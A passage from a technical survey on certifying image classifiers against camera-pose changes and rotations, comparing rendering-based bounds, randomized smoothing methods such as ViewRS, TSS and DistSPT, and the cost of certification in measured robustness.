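Estornell and colleagues did not test a classifier, but the same bounds could be fed into one, with a sign, a lamp post and the background as three layers. This would require someone to supply the layers, including the part of the background hidden by the sign. They are available in a simulator but not in a single photograph.

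Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, drop the flat surface altogether and compute bounds on the output of a renderer. One of the two kinds they support stores a scene as up to a million soft coloured blobs. For each small range of camera positions, the program bounds every step of the drawing, including which blobs hide which others, and passes the resulting pixel bounds to a verifier. To test a CIFAR-10 classifier, the researchers moved the camera in a full circle around an object and divided the circle into 62,832 pieces:

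| Object | Pieces with no error in sampled views | Certified pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Car | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 hours |
| Truck | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |

The true share of safe pieces lies between the two percentages. For the truck, the classifier makes confirmed errors in 28% of the pieces, and another 40% remain undecided. The traffic-sign results don't include this comparison.

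These certificates apply to the reconstructed scene, so they hold for the real object only as far as the reconstruction is accurate. Ji and colleagues also give each blob a single fixed colour, so their proofs for these scenes, like those for flat ones, do not cover reflections that change with the viewpoint.

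## Certificates for views around a three-dimensional object

One photograph doesn't show an object's far side, so a certificate for views around the object needs a renderer. Ji and colleagues computed limits that hold for every picture the renderer could draw over a range of poses. Randomized smoothing only needs the renderer to draw the object from many random poses. It then runs the network on each picture and counts the votes.

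### Why poses add when rotated pictures don't

A renderer draws every view directly from the scene, so the theorem for angles holds without any allowance for interpolation error. If someone moves the camera 15° round a mug and smoothing adds a random 15°, the renderer draws the mug once, at 30°. When software rotates a picture twice, the second rotation starts from pixels that interpolation has already blurred.

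The individual guarantee also becomes simple again. If the camera has moved from pose v to v + γ, a system that has the scene model and knows its current pose can compute a certificate at v + γ. Moving back by γ gives exactly the original view, so the certificate covers that view if its radius is larger than γ.

But the system then needs the scene model whenever it votes, or it has to move a real camera to each random pose and take a photograph. A system that already has an accurate model of the mug in front of it will seldom need a classifier to label the mug. These certificates are therefore most useful for testing a network in advance on scanned objects.

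Camera movements also don't always add. Two turns about the same axis do, but the result of turns about different axes depends on their order. Order also matters when a turn is combined with a shift, as it does for flat pictures. If the camera turns by 7° and then moves 10 cm to its right, it ends up about 12 mm from where it would be if it had moved first, because the turn changes which direction is its right.

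### Votes from random camera positions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, applied smoothing to camera poses in a simulated room. Their test set, MetaRoom, has 20 objects, such as a water bottle and a rubber duck, placed one at a time on a table. The program stores the room as coloured points about 2.5 mm apart. To draw a picture, it projects the points onto the image and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest point that lands in it.

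This method reproduces parallax and occlusion, which a homography leaves out. A sideways move of 5 cm at a distance of 2.8 m shifts the object by about 7 pixels in a picture 160 pixels wide.

Their theorem covers three shifts combined with a turn about one fixed axis, and its proof assumes that all four numbers add. The example of the 7° turn shows that the shifts don't quite add. The theorem is still correct if the random shifts have the same standard deviation in every direction, because turning such noise leaves its distribution unchanged. If the standard deviations differ, as the theorem allows, the proof has a gap. The experiments vary one number at a time, so they avoid the problem.

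Each certificate used 1,000 random camera positions and a risk α of 1%. The standard deviation of the noise equalled the limit of the range, for example 10 cm for a range of ±10 cm, so the winning label needed about 84% of the votes for the certificate to cover the whole range. The table gives the results for a smoothed ResNet-50 trained with random camera motion. The fourth column is the share of pictures that it labelled correctly at all 100 tested positions.

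| Motion | Range | Clean accuracy | Correct at all 100 positions | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards and backwards | ±10 cm | 86.7% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Vertical | ±5 cm | 94.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.0% | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Pitch | ±2.5° | 94.2% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Yaw | ±2.5° | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

Much of this certified accuracy comes from training with camera motion. Without that training, certified accuracy was 50.8% for sideways motion and 56.7% for pitch. Voting also helped, since the base network alone, with the same training, classified only 63.3% of the pictures correctly at all 100 sideways positions.

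These figures are far higher than those for flat scenes, but the task was easier. The network had seen all 20 objects in the same room during training, from directions at least 15° away from those in the test. The test therefore measures robustness to new camera poses but not to new objects. The walls, floor and table were also given a rough texture to avoid reflections.

Hu and colleagues also mounted a camera on a robot arm and photographed six real objects. They used 10 random positions per vote and computed no certificates. Over ranges of ±1.25 cm and ±2.5°, voting raised the share of pictures labelled correctly at all 10 tested positions by 0.1 to 3.5 percentage points, with gains for every kind of motion. A certificate based on a vote over 1,000 positions would have required 1,000 photographs for each prediction.

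### Noise on the pixels instead of the camera

A second method avoids this camera shaking. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, render the scene from evenly spaced poses and certify each picture against pixel noise. As in *TSS*, the balls around these pictures must also cover every pose in between. The point cloud makes the gaps easy to bound:

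1. As the camera moves, a pixel keeps one colour for as long as the same point is the nearest one in it. Its colour therefore changes in steps.
2. Choose poses so close together that no step is shorter than the gap between two neighbours. Between two neighbouring poses, each pixel then has the colour it has at one of them.
3. Let D be the ℓ2 distance between the two neighbouring pictures. A picture taken between them differs from the first only in the pixels that have already changed, and from the second only in those that have not.
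4. The two squared distances add up to D², so the smaller is at most D²/2. Every picture in between lies within D/√2 of one of its neighbours.
5. If the smallest certified radius is larger than the largest D/√2, the label is the same over the whole range.

For example, if neighbouring pictures are at most 0.8 apart, a certified radius above 0.57 is enough.

The poses have to be extremely close together. For a range of ±10 mm towards the object, the method rendered 3,500 pictures, one every 0.006 mm. Hu and colleagues compare this with the 10,000 pictures that camera-motion smoothing needs for 10,000 votes. But the earlier experiments used only 1,000 votes, and by that standard the newer method needs more pictures. It also needs more runs of the network, 35 million to certify one view if each of the 3,500 pictures gets 10,000 noisy copies. Its practical advantage is that it can use a fixed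 set of pictures prepared in advance.

With the same base network, camera-motion smoothing certified 49.1% of the MetaRoom pictures for ±10 mm, and pixel-wise smoothing certified 22.3%. Pixel-wise smoothing certified 39.2% when a separate model first removed some of the noise from each copy. The 49.1% is lower than the 81.7% in the table, even though the range is ten times smaller. This is probably because this network was trained for noisy pixels.

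Without noise removal, widening the range from ±10 mm to ±100 mm reduced the result only from 22.3% to 14.2%. As with *TSS*, the network's difficulty with noisy pictures seems to matter more than how far the camera moves.

One variant needs points from only a single camera position, and a depth camera can supply them. It requires 5,900 pictures and assumes that any surface coming into view lies behind a known surface close to it in the picture. This assumption holds when a mug's handle first appears from behind the mug, but fails once the camera has moved far enough round for the handle to point towards it. No one has validated the method with real photographs.

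### ViewRS: six numbers and a neural rendering

ViewRS applies smoothing to a much wider range of views. It comes from *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, which extends the work of Ruan and colleagues. The method uses the theorem that Alfarra and colleagues proved for *DeformRS*, but with a renderer in place of the software that distorts a flat picture. (A related method, 3DeformRS, uses the same approach for networks that classify clouds of points directly.)

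The renderer is a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw a pixel, the program follows the pixel's ray through the scene and blends the colours along it, with dense points hiding those behind them. The researchers fit a separate NeRF to many pictures of each object, using a fast version called Instant-NGP.

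The certificate for one object is computed as follows:

1. Describe the camera by three angles, ψ, θ and φ, and three shifts, Δx, Δy and Δz.
2. Start from a natural view, with φ = 65° and the other five numbers at zero.
3. Draw 1,000 random changes to the six numbers from a normal distribution with σ = 0.1, and render the object from each resulting pose.
4. Run the network on the 1,000 renderings and compute a lower bound on the winning label's share p_A, with α = 0.001.
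5. The certified radius is 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(p_A), measured as an ℓ2 distance in the six numbers.

A radius of 0.1 requires about 877 of the 1,000 votes. The text gives 0.1 as the variance of the noise, but the formula uses the same symbol for the standard deviation.

### What a radius of 0.1 covers

Since the six numbers include both angles and distances, a radius of 0.1 has no meaning until the numbers share a scale. The description of ViewRS doesn't define this scale, but it gives the changes that a radius of 0.1 allows. These changes match one tenth of half of each parameter's range, except that the first two angles are listed in the wrong order. In the corrected table below, the last column shows how far each number can move if all six change by the same share of their ranges. The camera starts 4 units of length from the centre of the scene.

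| Parameter | Full range | Largest change on its own | Largest change if all six move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | −180° to 180° | 18° | 7.3° |
| θ | −30° to 30° | 3° | 1.2° |
| φ | 20° to 160° | 7° | 2.9° |
| Δx | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Δy | −1 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Δz | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The third column does not define a box of permitted changes. The corner of such a box, where all six numbers are at their limits, is at a distance of √6 × 0.1, or 0.245. The sampling ceiling for 1,000 votes is 2.46σ, which is 0.246 here. Certifying the whole box therefore requires a unanimous vote, because a single vote for another label would lower the radius to about 0.236.

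This scale also makes the radius depend on the ranges the researchers chose. A 3° change in θ counts as much as an 18° change in ψ only because the range of θ is six times narrower. If they had let θ run from −60° to 60° and kept σ at 0.1, the noise in θ would have doubled, and a radius of 0.1 would have meant 6° in θ. Average radii from two studies are comparable only if both used the same ranges.

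Even without this scaling, distances between angle coordinates differ from actual rotations. At θ = 30°, two changes of the same coordinate distance can turn the camera by different amounts: raising both ψ and φ by 7° turns it by about 7° in total, while raising one and lowering the other by 7° turns it by about 12°. The two axes are not at right angles at this θ, so the turns partly cancel in the first case and reinforce each other in the second. ViewRS starts at θ = 0, where the axes are at right angles, so this distortion is small within its certified radii. It would matter more for a certificate that started from a tilted view.

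### Training on the worst views

Ruan and colleagues developed viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), which repeatedly searches for views that the network gets wrong and trains on them. The search uses an attack called GMVFool. It places 15 bell curves over the space of the six numbers that define a view, renders views drawn from the curves, and moves the curves towards the views with the highest loss. A further term keeps the curves spread out so that the search finds several kinds of bad view for each object.

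VIAT repeats the search for only a random selection of objects at each stage, because searching for all of them would take too long. Half the time, it also draws a view from the curves of another object in the same class, because different sofas, for example, tend to fool a network from similar directions. The training mix contains one rendering for every 32 ordinary photographs.

The objects come from IM3D, a collection of 1,000 computer-made 3D models in 100 ImageNet classes. On views chosen by GMVFool, VIAT raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 9.0% to 59.6%, while training on randomly chosen views raised it to 33.5%. VIAT raised the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 from 29.1% to 83.1%, while training on random views raised it to 67.3%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs of these classes changed by less than half a percentage point.

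ViewRS then measured the certified results for eight networks before and after this training. The test set appears to be the tenth of IM3D held out from training, or about 100 objects.

| Network | ACR, standard | ACR, VIAT | Certified accuracy, standard | Certified accuracy, VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.105 | 0.150 | 41% | 77% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.085 | 0.131 | 29% | 61% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 0.079 | 0.112 | 32% | 61% |
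| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.081 | 0.129 | 24% | 66% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.097 | 0.132 | 31% | 67% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.167 | 0.201 | 78% | 94% |
| DeiT-B | 0.158 | 0.183 | 78% | 91% |
| Swin-B | 0.184 | 0.193 | 85% | 90% |

For the ResNet-50, the average radius rose from the equivalent of 19° to 27° in ψ alone, or from 3.2° to 4.5° in θ alone. The researchers note that VIAT helped the first five networks, which use convolutions, more than the last three, which are transformers. This is probably due in part to the limit on the radius, since the standard Swin-B already averaged 75% of the maximum and had little room to improve. Swin-B's gain of 5 points in certified accuracy could also be chance in a test with about 100 objects, whereas the ResNet-50's gain of 36 points is too large to be.

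The main text doesn't define certified accuracy. The obvious definition, the share of objects labelled correctly with any positive radius, doesn't fit the reported figures. Under that definition, the share is 24% for the standard EfficientNet-B0. Even if all of those objects reached the ceiling of 0.246 and the rest counted as zero, the ACR would be 0.24 × 0.246 = 0.059, but the reported value is 0.081. The standard ResNet-50's reported ACR of 0.105 also exceeds its limit of 0.101.

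The figures would be consistent if certified accuracy referred to a fixed radius between about 0.03 and 0.18. A radius of 0.1 is a plausible guess, since the researchers convert that radius into degrees. Alternatively, they may have averaged the radii differently, or 0.1 may actually have been the variance, which would raise the ceiling to 0.78. The averages also share ACR's general weakness of rewarding nearly unanimous votes. VIAT improves both measures, but it is unclear which guarantee the 77% or 94% refers to.

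### 78% certified and 11.8% accurate

The standard ViT-B/16 has a certified accuracy of 78% in this table, but it labels only 11.8% of the pictures in ImageNet-V+ correctly. The two figures are compatible because they are for different views.

ImageNet-V+ contains about 100,000 renderings of the IM3D objects, from views that GMVFool selected to fool a ViT-B/16, so that network scores low by construction. Other networks also scored low, with 15.7% for a standard ResNet-50, 24.0% for a standard Swin-B and 29.4% for the best of 40 networks trained on ImageNet. Most of the objects remain recognisable, though, since BLIP-2, a vision-language model from 2023, labelled 57.9% of the pictures correctly.

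GMVFool could also search the full circle in ψ and the whole range of the other five numbers. A ViewRS certificate covers a far smaller range around a natural view, up to the ceiling of 0.246, which is 44° in ψ, 7° in θ or 17° in φ.

In six dimensions the difference is enormous. A ball of radius 0.246 fills about one part in 56,000 of the box that GMVFool searched, and a ball of radius 0.1 about one part in 12 million. A network could have the highest possible radius for every object and still fail almost everywhere else. (ViewRS also certifies the smoothed classifier, while the 11.8% is for the base network.)

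After VIAT, the ViT-B/16 scored 75.5% on ImageNet-V+. This shows that training can remove many of the bad views, but ImageNet-V+ is a weak test of performance on new objects because it uses all 1,000 IM3D objects, and nine tenths of them were available for training.

### Bounds on every rendering

The smoothed classifier needs a renderer for every prediction. If the proof is about the base network instead, only the proof needs the scene model, and the finished system can label a single photograph as usual. In March 2025, Yangge Li, Chenxi Ji and colleagues published a first version of abstract rendering, which computed pixel bounds for scenes with up to 750,000 coloured blobs. The later version by Ji and colleagues added neural radiance fields and used the bounds to certify networks.

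The hardest step for blobs is deciding which are in front. Suppose two white blobs overlap in a pixel. The first blocks 80% of the light and the second 50%, and the second is always one unit further away. The pixel's brightness is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. As the camera moves, the first blob's depth varies from −1 to 1 and the second's from 0 to 2. A program that handles each range separately has to allow for either blob being in front, and its bounds on the brightness run from 0.6 to 1.2.

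The improved method keeps track of the difference between the two depths, which is always 1, so the first blob must stay in front. In this simplified example, the method gives exactly 0.9. In real scenes the order can change, and the bounds remain wider. When the camera moved 2 m past an aeroplane made of blobs, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds on a pixel's colour was 0.41, compared with a gap of 0.15 between the lowest and highest colours in sampled pictures.

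With a radiance field the points along each ray keep a fixed order, which makes the bounds tighter. For the same movement, the average gap was 0.33. Ji and colleagues also certified the CIFAR-10 classifier on radiance fields of an aeroplane and a car as the camera circled them. They divided the circle into 3,142 pieces of about 0.11° each:

| Object | Angle of the camera above the object | Pieces with no error in sampled views | Certified pieces | Time |
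|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | about 64° | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 hours |
| Car | about 7° | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2.0 hours |

For the aeroplane, the proof covers nearly all of the pieces where the sampled views showed no error, so the certified share is low because of the classifier's errors. In the earlier test with blobs, the camera was only about 14° above the aeroplane, and sampling found no error in 96.0% of the pieces. The two tests used different scene models, so the change in camera height may not explain the whole drop. But that explanation fits the results on ImageNet-V+, where networks that do well from the usual directions fail from others.

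These proofs cover only one parameter. With the circle divided into 3,142 pieces, certifying 18° in either direction takes 314 proofs. Dividing each of the other five ViewRS parameters into just 10 pieces would raise that to about 31 million. Smoothing needs 1,000 renderings regardless of the number of parameters, but its radius limits their combined change.

### The rendering and the object

Applying any of these certificates to the real object, rather than its rendering, would require a limit on how much a photograph can differ from the rendering at the same pose, and a proof that no difference within that limit changes the label. None of the experiments described here provides either.

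The differences between the reconstructions and their reference pictures are large compared with the pixel changes that current methods can certify. Converted to a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the figures that Ji and colleagues report give a typical error per pixel value of about 0.04 for the aeroplane made of blobs, 0.07 for its radiance field, and between 0.08 and 0.12 for a real garden.

An error of 0.04 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture adds up to an ℓ2 distance of 2.2. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, the best training method certified only 23% of the pictures at a distance of 1.75. Shrinking a large rendering averages out some of its error, so the real distance may be smaller. Even so, an ordinary pixel-noise certificate probably couldn't cover the error for most pictures.

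The reference pictures of the aeroplane and the IM3D objects were computer-generated. Pictures of real objects add reflections, dirt, changing light and a background. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, VIAT raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 50 points on renderings from views chosen by GMVFool, but by only 0.5 to 5.5 points on videos of five kinds of real object. The gain on videos was smaller partly because they show more ordinary views, and the standard network was already 97.7% accurate on mugs. But accuracy on chairs had plenty of room for improvement and rose only from 38.8% to 39.8%.

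One way to narrow the gap is to let the scene vary as well as the camera. Ji and colleagues computed pixel bounds for a street scene while the positions or opacity of the blobs in its trees changed within set limits. The bounds were about 1.6 to 2.5 times as wide as the variation in sampled pictures. If the limits on the blobs included the reconstruction's errors, a proof for every scene within those limits would also cover the real trees, apart from effects such as reflections that the blobs cannot represent. The researchers did not use the bounds to certify a classifier, and they leave inaccurate scene models to future work.

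## What a guarantee costs in measured robustness

Provable robustness has a reputation for making classifiers worse. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, describe the usual view, which is that training a network to suit a verifier lowers its accuracy under real attacks. The argument has four steps:

1. For any one classifier, certified accuracy cannot exceed attacked accuracy, and attacked accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.
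2. Certified accuracy falls short of attacked accuracy partly because proofs are loose and partly because attacks miss errors.
3. To certify more images, developers change the classifier, for example by retraining it or adding noise to its input.
4. The changed classifier has a lower attacked accuracy than the one they would otherwise have used.

Even if the first three steps are all true, the guarantee might not reduce measured robustness. The trade-off depends on the fourth step, and for rotation the evidence on that step is mixed.

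### Three accuracies in order

If an image is correctly labelled and has a certificate for ±30°, no rotation in that range can change its label, so it also counts towards attacked accuracy. If the attacker may leave the image upright, any image that survives the attack must also be correctly labelled when upright, so it counts towards clean accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper on training networks to be provably robust to pixel changes, reports clean, attacked and certified accuracy and notes that attacked accuracy cannot be lower than certified accuracy.

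This ordering holds only when the classifier, images and range are the same, so one classifier's certified accuracy can exceed another's attacked accuracy. Sampled proofs can also break the ordering slightly because they can be false. In *TSS*, Li and colleagues accept a 0.1% risk of a false certificate per image, so their 500 test images should produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average.

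Their CIFAR-10 classifier has a certified accuracy of 63.6% for rotations of up to ±30°, and it still classified 69.2% of the images correctly under the most successful attack. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two. The gap is 28 images. For each of them, either the predicted label never changes and the proof is too loose to show it, or the label changes at an angle that the attack didn't try.

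Searching harder helps tell these cases apart. Li and colleagues used three attacks. One tries random angles from the whole range, and another favours angles near the ends, where errors seem more likely. The third starts from random angles and takes ten steps from each in the direction that increases the network's loss. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy under the plain random search was 71.8% with 10 angles, 69.8% with 50 and 69.2% with 100. Going from 50 to 100 angles found errors on only three more images, so most of the 28 undecided ones are probably safe.

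The strength of the attack matters much more for an undefended network, one trained only for accuracy on clean pictures. On ImageNet, the undefended network kept 47.8% accuracy under 10 random angles, 40.0% under 100 and 37.0% under the step-by-step attack. Over the same attacks, the *TSS* classifier fell only from 40.2% to 37.8%. The undefended network is therefore more than 7 points ahead when tested with 10 angles, but the two are about level under the step-by-step attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that measured robustness can fail under a stronger attack, while certificates are rigorous but often conservative.

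The strongest attack isn't obvious in advance. Against the *TSS* classifier on ImageNet, the step-by-step attack lowered accuracy only to 39.4%, while random angles lowered it further. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) had already found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that gradient-based attacks work well for pixel noise but do not reliably find the worst rotation or shift.

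### What *TSS* gained and lost

The table compares the undefended networks with the *TSS* classifiers. The figures for performance under attack are the lowest that any of the three attacks reached with 100 starting angles.

| | MNIST, ±50° | CIFAR-10, ±30° | ImageNet, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 98.6% | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| Undefended, attacked | 11.0% | 21.4% | 37.0% |
| *TSS*, clean | 99.4% | 82.6% | 46.2% |
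| *TSS*, attacked | 98.2% | 69.2% | 37.8% |
| *TSS*, certified | 97.4% | 63.6% | 30.4% |

On MNIST, the guarantee did not reduce measured robustness. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's clean accuracy was 6 points lower than the undefended network's, but its accuracy under attack was 48 points higher. Even its certified accuracy was about three times the undefended network's accuracy under attack. For a narrower range of ±10°, the gain was smaller, with accuracy under attack rising from 65.4% to 76.4%.

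On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 28 points and attacked accuracy hardly changed (37.8% and 37.0%, a difference of four images out of 500). Under attack, the *TSS* classifier still correctly labels about 82% of the photographs it gets right when they are upright, compared with about 50% for the undefended network. But it mislabels so many upright photographs that the two totals are nearly the same. *TSS* is more accurate than the undefended network when the attacker can do more than rotate. If the attacker can also change brightness by up to 20%, accuracy is 36.8% for *TSS* and 21.2% for the undefended network. With small pixel changes as well, it is 36.4% and 14.0%.

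An undefended network is a weak baseline, though. The *TSS* networks in the table were trained on pictures rotated by up to 55° (MNIST) or 35° (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), with random noise and brightness changes, so part of their gain comes from that training rather than from anything a proof requires. According to Engstrom and colleagues, adding transformed pictures to the training set helps relatively little against rotations and shifts. They got much larger gains from robust optimisation, which trains on the most damaging versions of each picture, and from combining predictions over several versions of the input. The fairest comparison for *TSS* would be a network that used both methods and was designed without regard to proofs.

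### Pixel noise is the expensive part

A certificate that doesn't require pixel noise can come with little loss of accuracy. For brightness changes of up to 40% on ImageNet, the classifier of Li and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 72.2%, about 2 points below the undefended network's. Under attack, its accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 18.4% for the undefended network, and its certified accuracy was 70.0%. The *TSS* proof for rotation, however, requires pixel noise.

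On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 classifier uses noise with σ = 0.05 and the ImageNet classifier uses σ = 0.5. ImageNet needs more noise because the same rotation changes more pixels in a larger image, so the certified balls around the sampled angles have to be larger. Halving the noise on ImageNet therefore cut certified accuracy to 9.8%. On CIFAR-10, raising σ from 0.05 to 0.12 lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 72.2% and certified accuracy from 63.6% to 59.0%.

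Mohapatra and colleagues explain why noise lowers accuracy. The images that a network labels "cat" form a region bordered by the regions of other labels. Near the edge of the region, most noisy copies of a picture can land outside it, and the vote then goes to a neighbouring label. The "cat" region shrinks as σ grows, and with enough noise it disappears. On an ImageNet network that had not trained on noise, voting with σ = 0.25 reduced accuracy on the median class from 78% to 10%, and σ = 0.5 reduced it to zero.

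Training on noisy images repairs much of this damage, but not all. With σ = 1 in both training and voting, a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 68% of ships correctly but only 22% of cats. An average over all classes therefore hides which classes lose the most accuracy.

### Smoothing without a proof

A classifier can also vote over random rotations and certify nothing. Fischer and colleagues call this version BaseSPT. It takes an ordinary network with no extra training, collects 1,000 votes with σ = 30° and ignores interpolation error. To test it, they rotated 1,000 images by up to 30°, each time using the worst of 100 random angles:

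| Images | Base network, clean | Base network, attacked | BaseSPT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 73% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91% | 13% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 26% | 85% |
| Traffic signs | 91% | 30% | 88% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 56% | 76% |

Voting recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to rotation but less of the accuracy lost to shifts. When the attacker moved MNIST digits by up to 4 pixels in each direction, voting raised accuracy from 3% to 53%.

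These results are probably somewhat too favourable. Fischer and colleagues appear to have chosen the worst angles for the base network and then tested BaseSPT on the same images. An attacker who looked for angles that split BaseSPT's own vote might succeed more often. Fischer and colleagues also scored three attacked versions of each image separately, so an image misclassified in one version still counts as two-thirds correct. Their undefended ImageNet network kept 56% accuracy under attack, compared with 37% to 40% for the one in *TSS*, so the two tests were not equally hard. The 85% for BaseSPT on CIFAR-10 is therefore not directly comparable with the 69.2% for *TSS*.

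The radius that the theorem would give BaseSPT is also unreliable, since it failed on 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 images. DistSPT repairs the proof, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 25% for ±30°. It labels 32% of upright images correctly, so by the ordering above its attacked accuracy cannot exceed 32%. Even if the 85% figure is 20 points too high, the guarantee came with a large loss of measured robustness in this case.

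Most of the loss happens before the proof considers any range of angles:

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, upright pictures | 91% |
| Network retrained for noise, with masked corners | 56% |
| The same network inside DistSPT's two layers of voting | 32% |
| The same classifier, certified for ±30° | 25% |

The drop from 91% to 56% has several causes, and the two networks also differ in design. Noise seems to be the largest cause. Fischer and colleagues trained a second network with about half as much noise, and it labelled 70% of masked and blurred pictures correctly. The mask lowered that network's accuracy by about 5 points and the blur had no measurable effect, although on ImageNet the blur lowered the base network's accuracy from 38% to 32%.

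DistSPT needs the mask and the blur. Removing both raised the largest interpolation error observed on CIFAR-10 from 0.51 to 18.2, far more than a vote over noisy copies can tolerate. But rotation proofs in general don't need them. When Fischer and colleagues added the mask to DeepG, the number of CIFAR-10 images it certified fell from 65 to 32 out of 100. *TSS* also uses a mask, but with a different proof and different training, and its clean accuracy is 82.6% for the same range of rotations. Most of what DistSPT loses therefore comes from its particular method.

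### Training for proofs and training against attacks

Deterministic verifiers such as Super-DeepG do not change the network, so running one does not reduce its measured robustness. Measured robustness falls if too few images pass and developers retrain the network so that the verifier can certify more of them. Nearly all research on this retraining concerns pixel changes.

Ideally, a network would train on the worst-case loss L*, the highest loss that any allowed change to the picture can cause. Finding L* exactly takes too long, so developers replace it with something they can compute:

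L_attack ≤ L* ≤ L_bound

Adversarial training minimises L_attack, the loss on the worst picture that an attack finds, while certified training minimises L_bound, the loss for the worst scores that a verifier cannot rule out. If the verifier's bounds are loose, certified training uses the network's capacity to guard against scores that none of the pictures being verified can produce.

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, compared adversarial training with the best of several certified methods, using AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, certified training had a clean error up to 25 percentage points higher than adversarial training and an error under attack up to 15 points higher. On TinyImageNet, the differences were up to 35 and 20 points. The exception was MNIST, where the best certified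 method had a lower error under attack than adversarial training when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1.

The gap grew with the size of the allowed changes and, on artificial data, as the classes moved closer together. It also depended on the shape of the set of allowed changes. In one experiment, the attacker could change an image only along a few random directions in pixel space. On CIFAR-10, the gap widened as the number of directions increased, up to 15 points in clean error and 5 in error under attack. De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that all these factors affect the gap through the number of neurons whose input could be either positive or negative, because the bounds are loosest at those neurons.

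The last experiment is the most relevant to rotation. A rotating image moves along a single curve, so it can vary far less than an image whose pixels change arbitrarily, and the penalty for certified training may be smaller. The results for CGT, which trains networks for deterministic rotation proofs, are consistent with this on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy stayed at 80.5%, but not on TinyImageNet, where it was at most 36%.

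De Palma and colleagues asked whether certified training could improve accuracy under attack if tuned for that purpose. They started from a weakness of fast adversarial training. Attacks with several steps make training slow, so developers often use a single-step attack. The network can then learn to resist that attack very well while its accuracy under stronger ones drops to almost zero, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

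They trained with Exp-IBP, a loss that can be set anywhere between L_attack and L_bound. With suitable settings, it prevented the failure and sometimes matched adversarial training with a five-step attack. On CIFAR-10, with shallower networks, longer training and large pixel changes, pure certified training beat a strong ten-step version of adversarial training. However, they report that a wide gap often remains between the best attacked accuracy from adversarial training and the best certified accuracy from certified training.

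Measured and certified robustness can also improve together. VIAT, a form of adversarial training, raised both the accuracy on adversarial viewpoints and the certified radius around ordinary ones.

### Robustness to rotation and robustness to pixel noise

A network has to withstand pixel noise before *TSS* or DistSPT can certify it for rotation. That would be a poor strategy if robustness to one came at the expense of robustness to the other. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that this happens in an artificial task with two classes. A version with invented numbers shows the idea:

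1. A picture has 10,000 faint pixels. Each is random with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is +0.02 for class A and −0.02 for class B. One further pixel, the marker, has a mean of +1 or −1.
2. A classifier that averages the faint pixels is right about 98% of the time, because the average varies by only 0.01. Shifting the picture doesn't affect it, since the average doesn't depend on where the pixels are.
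3. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.04 in the wrong direction, the means swap and this classifier is wrong about 98% of the time.
4. A classifier that reads the marker hardly notices a change of 0.04. But shifting the picture by up to 3 pixels each way can move the marker to any of 49 positions, where it is hard to tell from the random pixels around it.

By the theorem, no classifier can do well against both attacks in a task of this kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a related result for clean accuracy. In some tasks, many weak clues give high accuracy on clean data, but a classifier has to ignore those clues to resist attacks.

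There is some evidence that photographs behave like this task, though they needn't. Schuchardt and Günnemann, in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022), cite two experimental studies in which training for robustness to pixel changes reduced robustness to transformations such as rotation, and vice versa. They note that neither study tested networks designed to be invariant to rotation.

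*Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) presents a training method that balances clean accuracy, robustness to pixel changes and robustness to spatial changes. It separates rotations and shifts, which move the whole picture, from local distortions, which move each part differently, and trains against both. It aims for a balance where no measure can improve without another getting worse. The method manages the conflict between these measures but does not show that the conflict is absent.

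The *TSS* results show that the conflict is mild when pixel changes are small. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could combine a rotation of up to 30° with a brightness change of up to 20% and a pixel change of ℓ2 size 0.05. Under this attack, the *TSS* classifier had 64.0% accuracy and the undefended network had 0.4%. On ImageNet, the required noise level lowers clean accuracy so much that it is hard to tell whether noise training also harms robustness to rotation in particular.

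### Invariance built into the network

Some networks give exactly the same output for every rotated version of their input, whatever their weights, so they need no proof for rotation. They are practical for point clouds, which are lists of coordinates such as a laser scanner produces, because a computer can rotate coordinates without interpolation.

Schuchardt and Günnemann show that building in invariance also strengthens certificates against other changes. Suppose a smoothed classifier ignores rotation and has a certificate for every point cloud within distance r of x. The proof for a changed cloud x′ is then short:

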